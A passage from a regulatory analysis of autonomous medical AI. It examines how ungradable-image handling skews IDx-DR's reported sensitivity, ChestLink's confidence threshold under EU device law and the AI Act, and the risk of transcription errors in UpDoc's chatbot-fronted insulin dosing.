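None of the controls sets a minimum share of poor-quality images that the check must catch, or a maximum share of patients it may leave without a diagnosis. The manufacturer must report accuracy "across the range of available device outcomes", but the regulation does not specify how to count these patients.

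The human factors plan required new operators to obtain four adequate photographs from at least 80% of patients, and they did so for 96%. However, the tool's own quality algorithm classified the photographs as adequate or not, so a more lenient check would have raised that figure. The trial offered some protection against this, because accepting many poor photographs would probably have lowered the tool's accuracy. A regulator therefore needs to consider imageability and accuracy together.

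If the tool gives no result, the labeling says staff should immediately retest the patient or refer them to an eye care provider. It warns that a patient who still has no result after eye drops may have retinopathy that threatens their sight.

### How declined patients change reported accuracy

The trial's sensitivity of 87.4% leaves out the 33 patients whose photographs the software rejected. The reading center had graded these patients from its own images, and 10 of them (30%) had more than mild retinopathy. If a study counts declined patients with disease as missed, its sensitivity becomes:

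sensitivity among patients with a result × share of patients with disease who get a result

For the trial, that is 87.4% × 198/208, or 83.2%. The difference is small because the software declined few patients.

It was much larger in a German hospital. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients who also had a full examination by an eye doctor. The software gave a result for only 1,145 of them (66.7%). The quality check rejected photographs from 438 patients, and another 133 had missing or incomplete photographs. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, 130 received no result.

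| How patients without a result are counted | Sensitivity in Abràmoff and colleagues | Sensitivity in Poschkamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 165 of 183 (90.2%) |
| Counted as missed | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 165 of 313 (52.7%) |
| All referred and examined | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 295 of 313 (94.2%) |

The US labeling aims for the result in the last row, but achieving it would have required the German hospital to send 900 of its 1,716 patients to an eye doctor, 571 of them only because they had no result. If half of those 571 attended, regardless of whether they had disease, sensitivity would be about 73%.

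The choice of method can also change which product looks better. Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, whose maker provided free analyses for the study. RetCAD gives a score even for photographs that it flags as poor. Among patients with a result, IDx-DR had the higher sensitivity (90.2% versus 70.4%). When missing results counted as misses, RetCAD had the higher sensitivity (60.1% versus 52.7%). If the hospital referred everyone without a result, IDx-DR would miss 18 patients with more than mild disease and RetCAD would miss 80, but RetCAD would need only 369 referrals. A reviewer who saw only the sensitivities for patients with a result would not see this tradeoff.

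Many studies have no independent grade for the patients they leave out. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, excluded 84 patients whose photographs IDx-DR had rejected, then reported that it detected 141 of 142 cases of referable disease, a sensitivity of 99.3%. In the worst case, where all 84 had the disease and the tool missed it every time, sensitivity would be 141 of 226, or 62%. If the tool missed every case but disease was only as common among the excluded patients as among the others, sensitivity would be about 89%. The range is wide because nobody had established which of the 84 patients had disease.

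Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case analysis for a different group, 40 patients who had no completed grade from the reading center. Assuming the software was wrong about all of them lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, which implies that about 16 of the 40 counted as missed disease. Counting the 10 declined patients with disease as missed too gives a sensitivity of 173 of 224, or about 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 82%. On these assumptions, the trial would not have ruled out a sensitivity below 75%. The assumptions are deliberately harsh, and the true sensitivity is probably higher.

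Regulators need reliable counts to do this calculation, but the FDA's summary gives the number of declined patients as 33 in one place and 38 in another. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that a meta-analysis of EyeArt, a competing tool, also found inconsistent reporting and handling of ungradable images. The same calculation applies to any tool that can decline a case, including X-ray software that reports a result only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

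### Ungradable images in recent studies

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, found a similar problem in a study of 875 patients. The software rejected photographs from 26.1% of them, and staff could not obtain any from another 10.5%. The patients came from the same hospital as those of Poschkamp and colleagues, over an overlapping period, so the study does not independently confirm their findings.

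Clinics that follow the US instructions should have fewer failures than the two German studies did. Neither study used eye drops, which 23.6% of patients in the pivotal trial needed, and Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow retakes after a rejection. Both also included children, whom the US authorization does not cover.

In the study by Hunfeld and colleagues, patients whose photographs the software rejected had an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who received a diagnosis. The software rejected photographs from about 60% of patients whose cataracts obscured the retina. Rejections also depended on the operator. One medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

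Hunfeld and colleagues also compared the check with eye doctors' judgments. Of all images, the software rejected 5.1% that the doctors could read and accepted 2.8% that they could not. Together with the overall rejection rate, these figures suggest that the check rejected roughly nine in ten of the images that doctors considered unreadable.

Some other eye-screening tools have much weaker checks. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze in 10 Danish practices. RetinaLyze's check rejected no images, while two experts classed 18.6% as ungradable. The experts' figure is somewhat inflated because an image counted as ungradable if they disagreed. Excluding the ungradable images raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%, but the study had only 19 diseased eyes, so the difference could be due to chance.

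In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders at an Indian health center found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software flagged only 4 of those (8%). A check can also be too strict. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), the software classed 20.9% of images as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders.

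Some products have no such check. The tool in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) classifies every examination as suspected disease or not. It mostly placed poor-quality images in the suspected group, which helps avoid missed diagnoses but adds referrals.

Two products that both advertise an image quality check may therefore give patients very different protection. A regulator could compare them by having outside graders assess a sample of accepted and rejected photographs from ordinary clinics.

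### What does not carry over to open-ended agents

LumineticsCore has a much narrower task than an agent such as Ruth's renewal app. It takes four photographs and produces one of three outputs, so a reading center can determine whether each diagnosis was right. A clinician grading Ruth's agent would have to judge every step of the renewal, including any question the agent should have asked but did not.

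An image check also works because blur is visible in the photograph itself, and the operator can take another. But a pharmacy record that is missing Ruth's spironolactone looks the same as a complete one, so a tool can't detect the omission from the record alone.

The trial tested a locked program. An agent built on another company's foundation model may behave differently after that company updates the model, so the original accuracy figures may no longer apply.

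Declining is also relatively safe in eye screening. The FDA cited retinopathy's usually slow progression as one reason later screenings could catch missed cases. Ruth, however, could run out of tablets within days if the app declined her renewal and no pharmacist followed up. A trial of her app would need to record how long each declined patient waited for a decision and whether they missed any doses.

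## ChestLink and European law: an X-ray tool that reports only when confident

ChestLink reads chest X-rays and issues the final report itself when it is highly confident that an image is normal. It leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for it in 2022, which allows sale throughout the European market. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the certificate was the first for a fully autonomous AI product in medical imaging. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in 2026.

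LumineticsCore checks its photographs before it looks for disease. ChestLink checks how confident it is in its finding, and the result determines whether any doctor reads the X-ray. Because ChestLink acts alone when its confidence passes a threshold, a regulator needs to know how many patients with disease it misses at that threshold and who measured that number.

### How the threshold works

Oxipit limits ChestLink to reporting normal X-rays because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and usually know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. The company wants ChestLink to report only on X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. The software sends the X-ray to a radiologist at the "slightest suspicion" of an abnormality.

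*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* illustrates one way to build such a check, using another product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3. The software scored each X-ray from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, such as nodules and fluid around the lungs. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a normality score. An X-ray whose highest abnormality score was 4 would have a normality score of 96 and count as normal with a threshold of 95. Broken ribs are not among the ten abnormalities, so a stricter threshold would not reliably keep an X-ray that showed only a broken rib from counting as normal.

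The table shows what a lower threshold gains and costs, using invented numbers for 1,000 X-rays, of which 600 are normal and 400 abnormal.

| Normality needed to skip the radiologist | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | 1 | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 95 | 240 | 6 | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| 85 | 420 | 40 | 46.0% | 8.7% |

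The last step, lowering the threshold from 95 to 85, clears another 214 X-rays, of which 34 (16%) are abnormal. The average error rate doesn't show this, so a manufacturer that wants to lower its threshold should report the error rate among the newly cleared cases separately.

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a Danish group measured this tradeoff on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists labeled the X-rays without seeing the software's output. The group then tested how many unremarkable X-rays the tool could clear at several levels of sensitivity, and graded missed findings by how much they mattered. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the tool's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than radiologists'. It also notes that the group used the tool off-label,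 so the result does not show that any product on sale uses a safe setting.

### The Danish study of 2023

The same group had earlier tested ChestLink independently. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard, classing 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal (617 of them critically abnormal) and 429 as normal.

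ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and all but one of the critical ones. Oxipit advertises a sensitivity of 99.9%. The software cleared 120 of the normal X-rays, which is 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, the share was 11.6%, according to an RSNA press release (2023).

ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 abnormal by the radiologists' standard. So 7.7% of its normal reports were wrong (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%), despite its high sensitivity. The rate was this high because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, which left few normal ones to clear. If only 20% had been abnormal, as Oxipit says can be true in primary care, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 0.8% of normal reports wrong. Some of the ten misses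 may also have been trivial, since the abnormal group included minor findings.

The hospitals' own radiology reports did worse, identifying 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. Radiologists may leave an unimportant old scar out of a report, which could explain some of the missed abnormal X-rays but hardly the missed critical ones. This comparison is the best evidence in ChestLink's favor, but the software reached its figure by leaving 91% of the X-rays to those same radiologists. ChestLink cleared ten abnormal X-rays, and the fairer comparison is how many of those ten the radiologists had reported correctly.

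### Other studies and the choice of standard

Other studies report far fewer errors, partly because they define an error differently. In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues ran ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. One author worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the program that sorted the original radiology reports into normal and abnormal.

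ChestLink cleared about 1,700 X-rays. After the researchers removed errors by the sorting program, 156 of the cleared X-rays still had an abnormal report from the original radiologist. Two radiologists on the study team reviewed these and judged that 147 showed nothing significant, which reduced the error rate from about 9% of cleared X-rays to 0.5%. The nine remaining misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint shadows in the lungs and one small collection of fluid.

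Many of the 147 decisions were probably reasonable, since healed rib fractures need no treatment. But the team also counted findings visible only from the side as insignificant, because the software could not yet read side views. For the X-rays that both ChestLink and the original radiologist had called normal, the team checked the reports but did not look at the images again. Any disease that both had missed therefore counted as a correct result.

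A larger study in Birmingham, England, also used existing reports as the standard. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives its results from 82,761 reports. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays as normal, including 426 in which a clinician had reported an abnormality. The team considered 15 of these discrepancies clinically significant.

Aditya Kale, who led the audit, later gave figures for a full year of X-rays in an interview that Oxipit published as *Dr. Aditya Kale*. ChestLink cleared just under 15,000 X-rays, or about a tenth of those within its scope. About 4% of its results disagreed with the original reports, and that share fell to 1% after a consultant's review. Kale considered immediate full use "a step too far" and wanted a shadow deployment first, in which the software would run on live cases without affecting care.

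Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this with a competing product, Annalise CXR, in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. They ran it silently at five English hospital sites for 12 months. It processed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 of them as normal. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.05%. The denominator is all the X-rays, including the 50,661 that the software would have left to a radiologist. Among the X-rays it classified as normal, the rate was 0.25%.

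| Study | Share of X-rays cleared | Errors as a share of cleared X-rays | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, ChestLink | 8.5% | 7.7% for any abnormality, 0.8% for critical ones | Three radiologists labeled every X-ray |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, ChestLink | 17.8% | 0.5% for potentially significant findings | Original reports; the team re-read disagreements |
| Birmingham study, ChestLink | About 12% | About 0.15% for clinically significant findings | Original reports; the team reviewed disagreements |
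| Storey and colleagues, Annalise | 20% | 0.25% for clinically significant findings | Original reports; experts reviewed disagreements |

The only study in which radiologists labeled every image has the highest error rate. It also had sicker patients than the Finnish study and counted minor findings, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from the labeling. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle on one before hospitals use these tools. Without one, a manufacturer can lower its reported error rate by calling more findings insignificant.

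### ChestLink in live use

Oxipit introduces ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on a hospital's past X-rays, then drafts reports that staff check, and finally issues reports on its own. Oxipit says periodic audits continue in the last stage.

Some sites are still at the middle stage. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, in which radiologists check ChestLink's draft reports, with autonomous use as a later goal. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses the software for preventive checkups, but the announcement includes no error rates. The three ChestLink studies all used past X-rays, so none shows what happens to patients when no doctor reads their X-rays.

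In the United Kingdom, a hospital could not legally let the software issue reports on its own, because radiation safety regulations require a human operator to sign each one, as Nash and colleagues explain. The report must also take account of why the doctor requested the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image has no basis for recommending one.

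Autonomous reporting also removes the usual way of finding errors. Hospitals compare radiologists' reports with each other, but a cleared X-ray has no second report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample. At the rates in the Birmingham study, this would detect only a large decline in the software's accuracy. A hospital that cleared 15,000 X-rays a year and re-read 5% of them would expect to find about one clinically significant miss a year, or about two if the software's miss rate doubled.

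### Outside review under the Medical Device Regulation

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a resulting decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

ChestLink is in class IIb. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, agrees with this classification and notes that products that only sort X-rays for a radiologist are generally in class IIa. It considers class IIb clearly adequate if ChestLink is meant only for outpatients. The argument for class III would be stronger in an emergency department, where a missed collapsed lung could kill. The instructions for use may settle whether ChestLink is meant only for outpatients, but Oxipit does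 not publish them.

Devices above class I need approval from a notified body, an organization that a national authority designates to assess them. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. For class IIb, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each group.

That documentation includes the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. The manufacturer specifies how much clinical evidence is enough and justifies that choice, and the notified body decides whether to accept it. Annex IX of the regulation allows the notified body to run tests itself or ask the manufacturer to run them, but it does not require the notified body to test a confidence threshold on X-rays the manufacturer has never seen.

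### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. ChestLink's class requires that assessment, so ChestLink is high-risk under the Act. Four of the Act's provisions matter most for a self-check.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the product's life, and the manufacturer must state that level in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum and does not specify a measure, so a manufacturer could report sensitivity and leave out the share of normal reports that are wrong.

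Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. For ChestLink, a useful log would hold each X-ray's score, the threshold and the software version, although the article does not list these.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to the product's risks and degree of autonomy. People must be able to override the system or stop it. The article doesn't require a doctor to approve each report, so an autonomous product can comply. But people can't override a wrong report if no one looks at the X-ray, so overseeing ChestLink would mainly mean checking a sample of the X-rays it cleared and being able to switch it off.

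Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the manufacturer fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The US predetermined change control plan is similar. Oxipit says it is working to clear more healthy patients, which could involve a new model or a lower threshold. If a notified body accepted a range of thresholds in advance, it would need error rates for the whole range, including for the newly cleared cases at the lower end of the range.

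None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to a lack of standards, guidance and assessment capacity. Under the Act's original transition rule, the duties apply to high-risk systems already on sale at the start date only if their design later changes significantly, so ChestLink could remain exempt if it has no such change.

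The Omnibus also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control is no longer high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer might describe a self-check as quality control. The exception should not apply if the check is all that prevents a diseased patient's X-ray from being reported as normal, because its failure would endanger health.

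### The proposed reform of device law

Medical devices may still be removed from the high-risk rules before 2028. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reports that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move them to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly. The final Omnibus dropped that change.

A separate bill to reform device law, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023, would have much the same effect. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* explains that the bill would take AI devices out of the high-risk framework unless the Commission later brought requirements back. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026) says it would also relax some classification rules and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee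 approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has kept most of the proposal. Lawmakers were still debating it in September 2026.

MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* makes the industry's case for a single set of rules. The trade association argues that device law is already rigorous and that AI Act duties add complexity without raising the standard. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) also thinks targeted guidance under device law could cover AI, but concedes that the AI Act deals more explicitly with bias and training data quality.

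TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organizations, disagrees. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned health ministers against removing medical devices from the AI Act. It has also criticized the member states' position on the reform, saying it would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks (TÜV-Verband, *Medizinprodukte*). Its members sell such checks, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, as do manufacturers, who would benefit from fewer checks.

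### Whether notified bodies test the threshold

Under device law, a notified body mainly examines the manufacturer's evidence about a self-check. That review can still be demanding, since a good assessor would ask why Oxipit chose its threshold, which patients it tested, and who decided that a missed finding was insignificant. But the regulation lets the notified body decide how deeply to pursue these questions, and it requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and class III devices. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone ran ChestLink on independent X-rays before approving it. The FDA's published summary for LumineticsCore at least lets them recalculate its results.

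The AI Act would give notified bodies stronger powers. Under the 2024 text, they can obtain a manufacturer's training and test data, and must run adequate tests themselves if the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy them. The dispute over the reform therefore concerns testing as well as duplicate paperwork. Taylor Wessing notes that even if medical devices stay under the Act, the Commission can limit requirements it considers equivalent to those in device law. If it treated the two kinds of review as equivalent, notified bodies could lose the duty to test.

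Testing before approval would also not detect a later decline in performance. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Warren Gefter argues that autonomous AI needs a reliable way to continuously detect changes in its performance, and that none exists. He accepts, though, that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal chest X-rays.

A notified body could test the threshold directly. It could obtain recent X-rays from hospitals that Oxipit has not worked with, have radiologists label them without seeing the software's output, and run the software at the threshold that customers will use. If it found no clinically significant error among 600 cleared X-rays, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.5%. Getting 600 cleared X-rays would take about 7,000 in total at the Danish hospitals' clearance rate, fewer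 than Keski-Filppula and colleagues analyzed. The radiologists would need to label only the 600 that the software cleared.

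## UpDoc: an insulin tool with fixed dosing rules behind a chatbot

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Patients talk to a chatbot, and separate software calculates the dose from a plan their clinician has set. UpDoc relies on fixed rules, whereas ChestLink uses a confidence score to decide whether to act.

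The chatbot therefore can't choose a dose, but it can still pass a wrong number to the software that does. A regulator needs to know how often that happens, and the public record contains no figure.

### How the product works

The clinician sets up the plan in a web portal, specifying the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target, formula for adjusting the dose, and how to respond to symptoms or to glucose that is too low or too high. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes two services that carry out the plan. The Conversation Service, or "UpDoc Agent", talks with the patient, and the Clinical Service handles the treatment plan and dose. Patients can speak or type their readings, or connect a glucose meter or a continuous glucose monitor (a sensor worn on the body).

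UpDoc's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes several self-checks. No adjustment can change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. The app can lower the dose every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app may change the dose or lock. Any other symptom locks the app, which then tells the patient to seek medical attention.

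The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The change control plan that the FDA authorized with the device requires it to stay that way. There are good reasons to keep a language model out of this step. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research in which general-purpose models made many dosing errors. The research came from Doximity, which sells a competing tool for verifying doses.

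### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav (K181916), an insulin dose calculator that the FDA cleared in February 2019, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). Both products calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's prescription. d-Nav patients enter data on a keypad or through a linked glucose meter. UpDoc added voice and chat, the symptom rules and the lock. It can also raise a dose as often as every three days, compared with once a week for d-Nav.

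The FDA's decision summary has "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The company's summary does list software, cybersecurity and human factors tests. The FDA's non-clinical heading probably refers to laboratory measurements, since the office that reviews diagnostic tests handled the application. For clinical studies, the company's summary confirms that "No clinical testing was performed."

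The human factors study included clinicians who manage diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varied experience with technology. The FDA concluded that participants could perform all critical tasks without errors that could compromise safety. The summary doesn't specify the number of participants, the tasks, the results or how patients entered their readings. If patients spoke their readings aloud, the study might have revealed speech recognition errors.

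The company also submitted a software file at the "major" level of concern, the highest of three levels in the FDA's 2005 guidance. The file contained requirements, a risk analysis, and evidence of testing "across anticipated use scenarios". The FDA found it acceptable. The published summary has no error rates for speech recognition, extracting readings from a conversation, or recording symptoms.

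Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that UpDoc did not need the De Novo route because of its narrow task and the limits set by the clinician. The FDA put it in an existing class II category, under a regulation that was written for lung function calculators and has no detailed special controls. Unlike LumineticsCore's De Novo decision, UpDoc's clearance therefore set no new controls for similar products, and a later company could cite UpDoc as its predicate.

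### Whether the cleared device uses a language model

In its June 2026 announcement, UpDoc (2026) called the product the first cleared medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The FDA's decision summary and the company's own summary refer only to voice and chat interfaces and the "UpDoc Agent", and neither mentions a language model or artificial intelligence.

*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December clearance but attributes the claim about language models to the company. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance. Innolitics also notes that 2024 press reports named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among UpDoc's models, whereas the FDA's public record does not identify any model, version or prompts.

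As recently as September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". It quoted a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, who said the FDA had not yet authorized a device with generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, but does not mention his company's claim. A month earlier, MedTech Dive had made the weaker claim that most authorized AI devices do not use generative AI.

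The FDA's 2026 definition of generative AI covers models that produce "derived synthetic content", including text and audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A language model that writes replies to patients fits that definition. If the cleared version works as UpDoc describes, the spokesperson's statement is wrong.

FDA records show only that the agency cleared an insulin device that holds conversations. Scripted software can do that too, so the records neither confirm nor rule out a language model. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency's list of AI devices is not comprehensive and relies mainly on AI terms in public summaries. UpDoc's summaries contain no such terms, so the list can't settle the question either. FDA encourages companies to disclose language models in those summaries but does not require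 it. It is therefore most accurate to say that FDA cleared a device whose maker says it uses a language model.

### When the app records the wrong reading

In this invented case, Marcus takes 30 units of long-acting insulin each evening. Every three days, the app averages his morning glucose readings. His plan raises the dose by 10% if the average is above 130 mg/dL, keeps it the same if the average is between 80 and 130, and lowers it by 10% if the average is below 80.

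His first two readings are 138 and 142. On the third morning he says "one forty", and the app records 104. The correct average, 140, would raise his dose to 33 units, but the app calculates 128 and leaves the dose at 30. The rules have worked as designed, and they don't stop the calculation because 104 is an ordinary reading.

One such error does little harm, because Marcus's glucose stays only slightly high for three more days and the next average may correct it. But the app could make the same error repeatedly if it has trouble with his accent or the way he says numbers. He might then take too little insulin for months, while his clinician sees a record in which his glucose looks well controlled.

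Errors that make a reading too high are more dangerous. Suppose the true readings are 124, 128 and 115, but the app records "one fifteen" as 150. The average rises from about 122 to 134, and the app adds three units that Marcus doesn't need. The 20% limit allows this, and it applies to each adjustment separately. If the plan allowed an increase every three days, three increases of 20% could take him from 30 units to nearly 52 within nine days. The clinician's maximum dose might stop the increases sooner, and so might a low reading, if the app recorded it correctly.

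The table shows how fixed rules of this kind would handle other errors.

| What goes wrong | Would the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| The calculated increase exceeds the limit in the plan | Yes, the limit applies |
| The patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover | The app locks, if it records the symptom |
| The app records 140 as 1,400 | Only if it rejects impossible readings |
| The app records 140 as 104 | No, and the dose may stay too low |
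| The app records 115 as 150 | No, and the dose may rise |
| The patient feels shaky but doesn't mention it | No |
| The patient mentions feeling shaky, but the app records no symptoms | No |
| The software calculates 13 units, but the chatbot tells the patient 30 | Only if something compares the message with the calculation |

According to UpDoc's summary, the product "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only lets patients log whether they have any. That is simple with a checkbox, but in a conversation a patient might say "I was a bit wobbly before lunch, but I'm fine now", and some part of the software has to classify that as a symptom or not. If it misses a symptom, the lock isn't triggered.

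The last row of the table concerns how the dose reaches the patient. Patients can receive their instructions from the chatbot, which could misstate a dose that the rules calculated correctly. A developer can reduce this risk by inserting the calculated number into a fixed sentence. The published documents don't show whether UpDoc does this.

The dose calculation and the limits on it both rely on the recorded reading, so both can miss an error in it. A useful check would need another source of information. The chatbot could repeat the number and ask the patient to confirm it, or show it on the screen before calculating a dose. Innolitics recommends such confirmations to developers, but the FDA documents do not describe one for UpDoc. The app keeps a log of readings that patients can view, so Marcus might notice the 104 if he looked.

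Readings sent directly from a device avoid the problem. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes another cleared app, which uses data from a continuous glucose monitor to adjust injected insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. UpDoc can use a monitor too, and a clinician could ask patients to connect one. But a glucose monitor can't detect a skipped injection or an unusual symptom, so patients would still need to report these in the conversation.

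### The trial of an earlier system

UpDoc's founders tested a similar idea in patients before starting the company. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults at Stanford clinics to usual care or to a program on an Amazon smart speaker. The program asked for their readings each day and adjusted their insulin with fixed rules that a clinician had approved.

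After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients who used the speaker (81%) had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 (25%) in usual care. The speaker group averaged 7.3 dose adjustments, compared with 1.6 in usual care. The speaker group had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar, and the program lowered the dose after each one. The usual care group had 10 mild episodes. Neither group had a severe episode.

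The trial is good evidence that frequent adjustments under fixed rules can help patients, but weak evidence that they are safe. Sixteen patients without a severe episode are compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks. The group using the speaker completed roughly 800 daily check-ins, but the published results do not include how often the program recorded a reading incorrectly.

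The trial also used different speech technology, Amazon's Alexa, and ended in 2022, before UpDoc existed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Vakili describes the system tested as a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". The company's announcement still presents the product as following from a "landmark clinical trial", so a reader could easily take the trial's results as evidence for the cleared app.

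### Is this a safe design or an untested one?

Many commentators regard the separation between chatbot and dosing rules as the product's main strength. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, describes the AI as on "a short leash". Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites another law firm, Nixon Law Group, which considers the clearance a possible blueprint for other developers. The design removes a serious hazard because the language model cannot prescribe a dose it invents through the Clinical Service. It also makes the dosing step easy to verify.

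Defenders of the clearance can also point out that a d-Nav patient can type 104 instead of 140 on the keypad, and that a patient with a paper diary can write down the wrong number. Voice entry might even reduce errors among people with poor eyesight or little experience of smartphones. For a 510(k), the relevant question is whether patients' data reach the dosing rules at least as accurately by voice as by keypad. UpDoc's summary states that testing showed the device to be as safe and effective as d-Nav, but it doesn't compare the accuracy of voice and keypad entry.

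Innolitics is otherwise positive about the design, but says the main remaining risk is whether the model will "extract and route the right facts" from the conversation. The FDA may have seen test results on this, since it notes that its public summaries omit most of what an application may contain. But doctors, hospitals and competitors can't check any such results the way they can check those from LumineticsCore's published trial.

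This matters because hospitals treat clearance as evidence. IntuitionLabs quotes the Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer calling it "an important factor" in the decision to pilot UpDoc. The company also describes wider uses than the FDA documents do, including arranging laboratory tests. A federal research agency has since chosen the company to lead work on an autonomous clinical system, according to UpDoc (2026). Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians double-check the system for now, because real clinics always bring unknowns that studies do not. That is sensible, but the resulting safety record will reflect the app and the physicians together.

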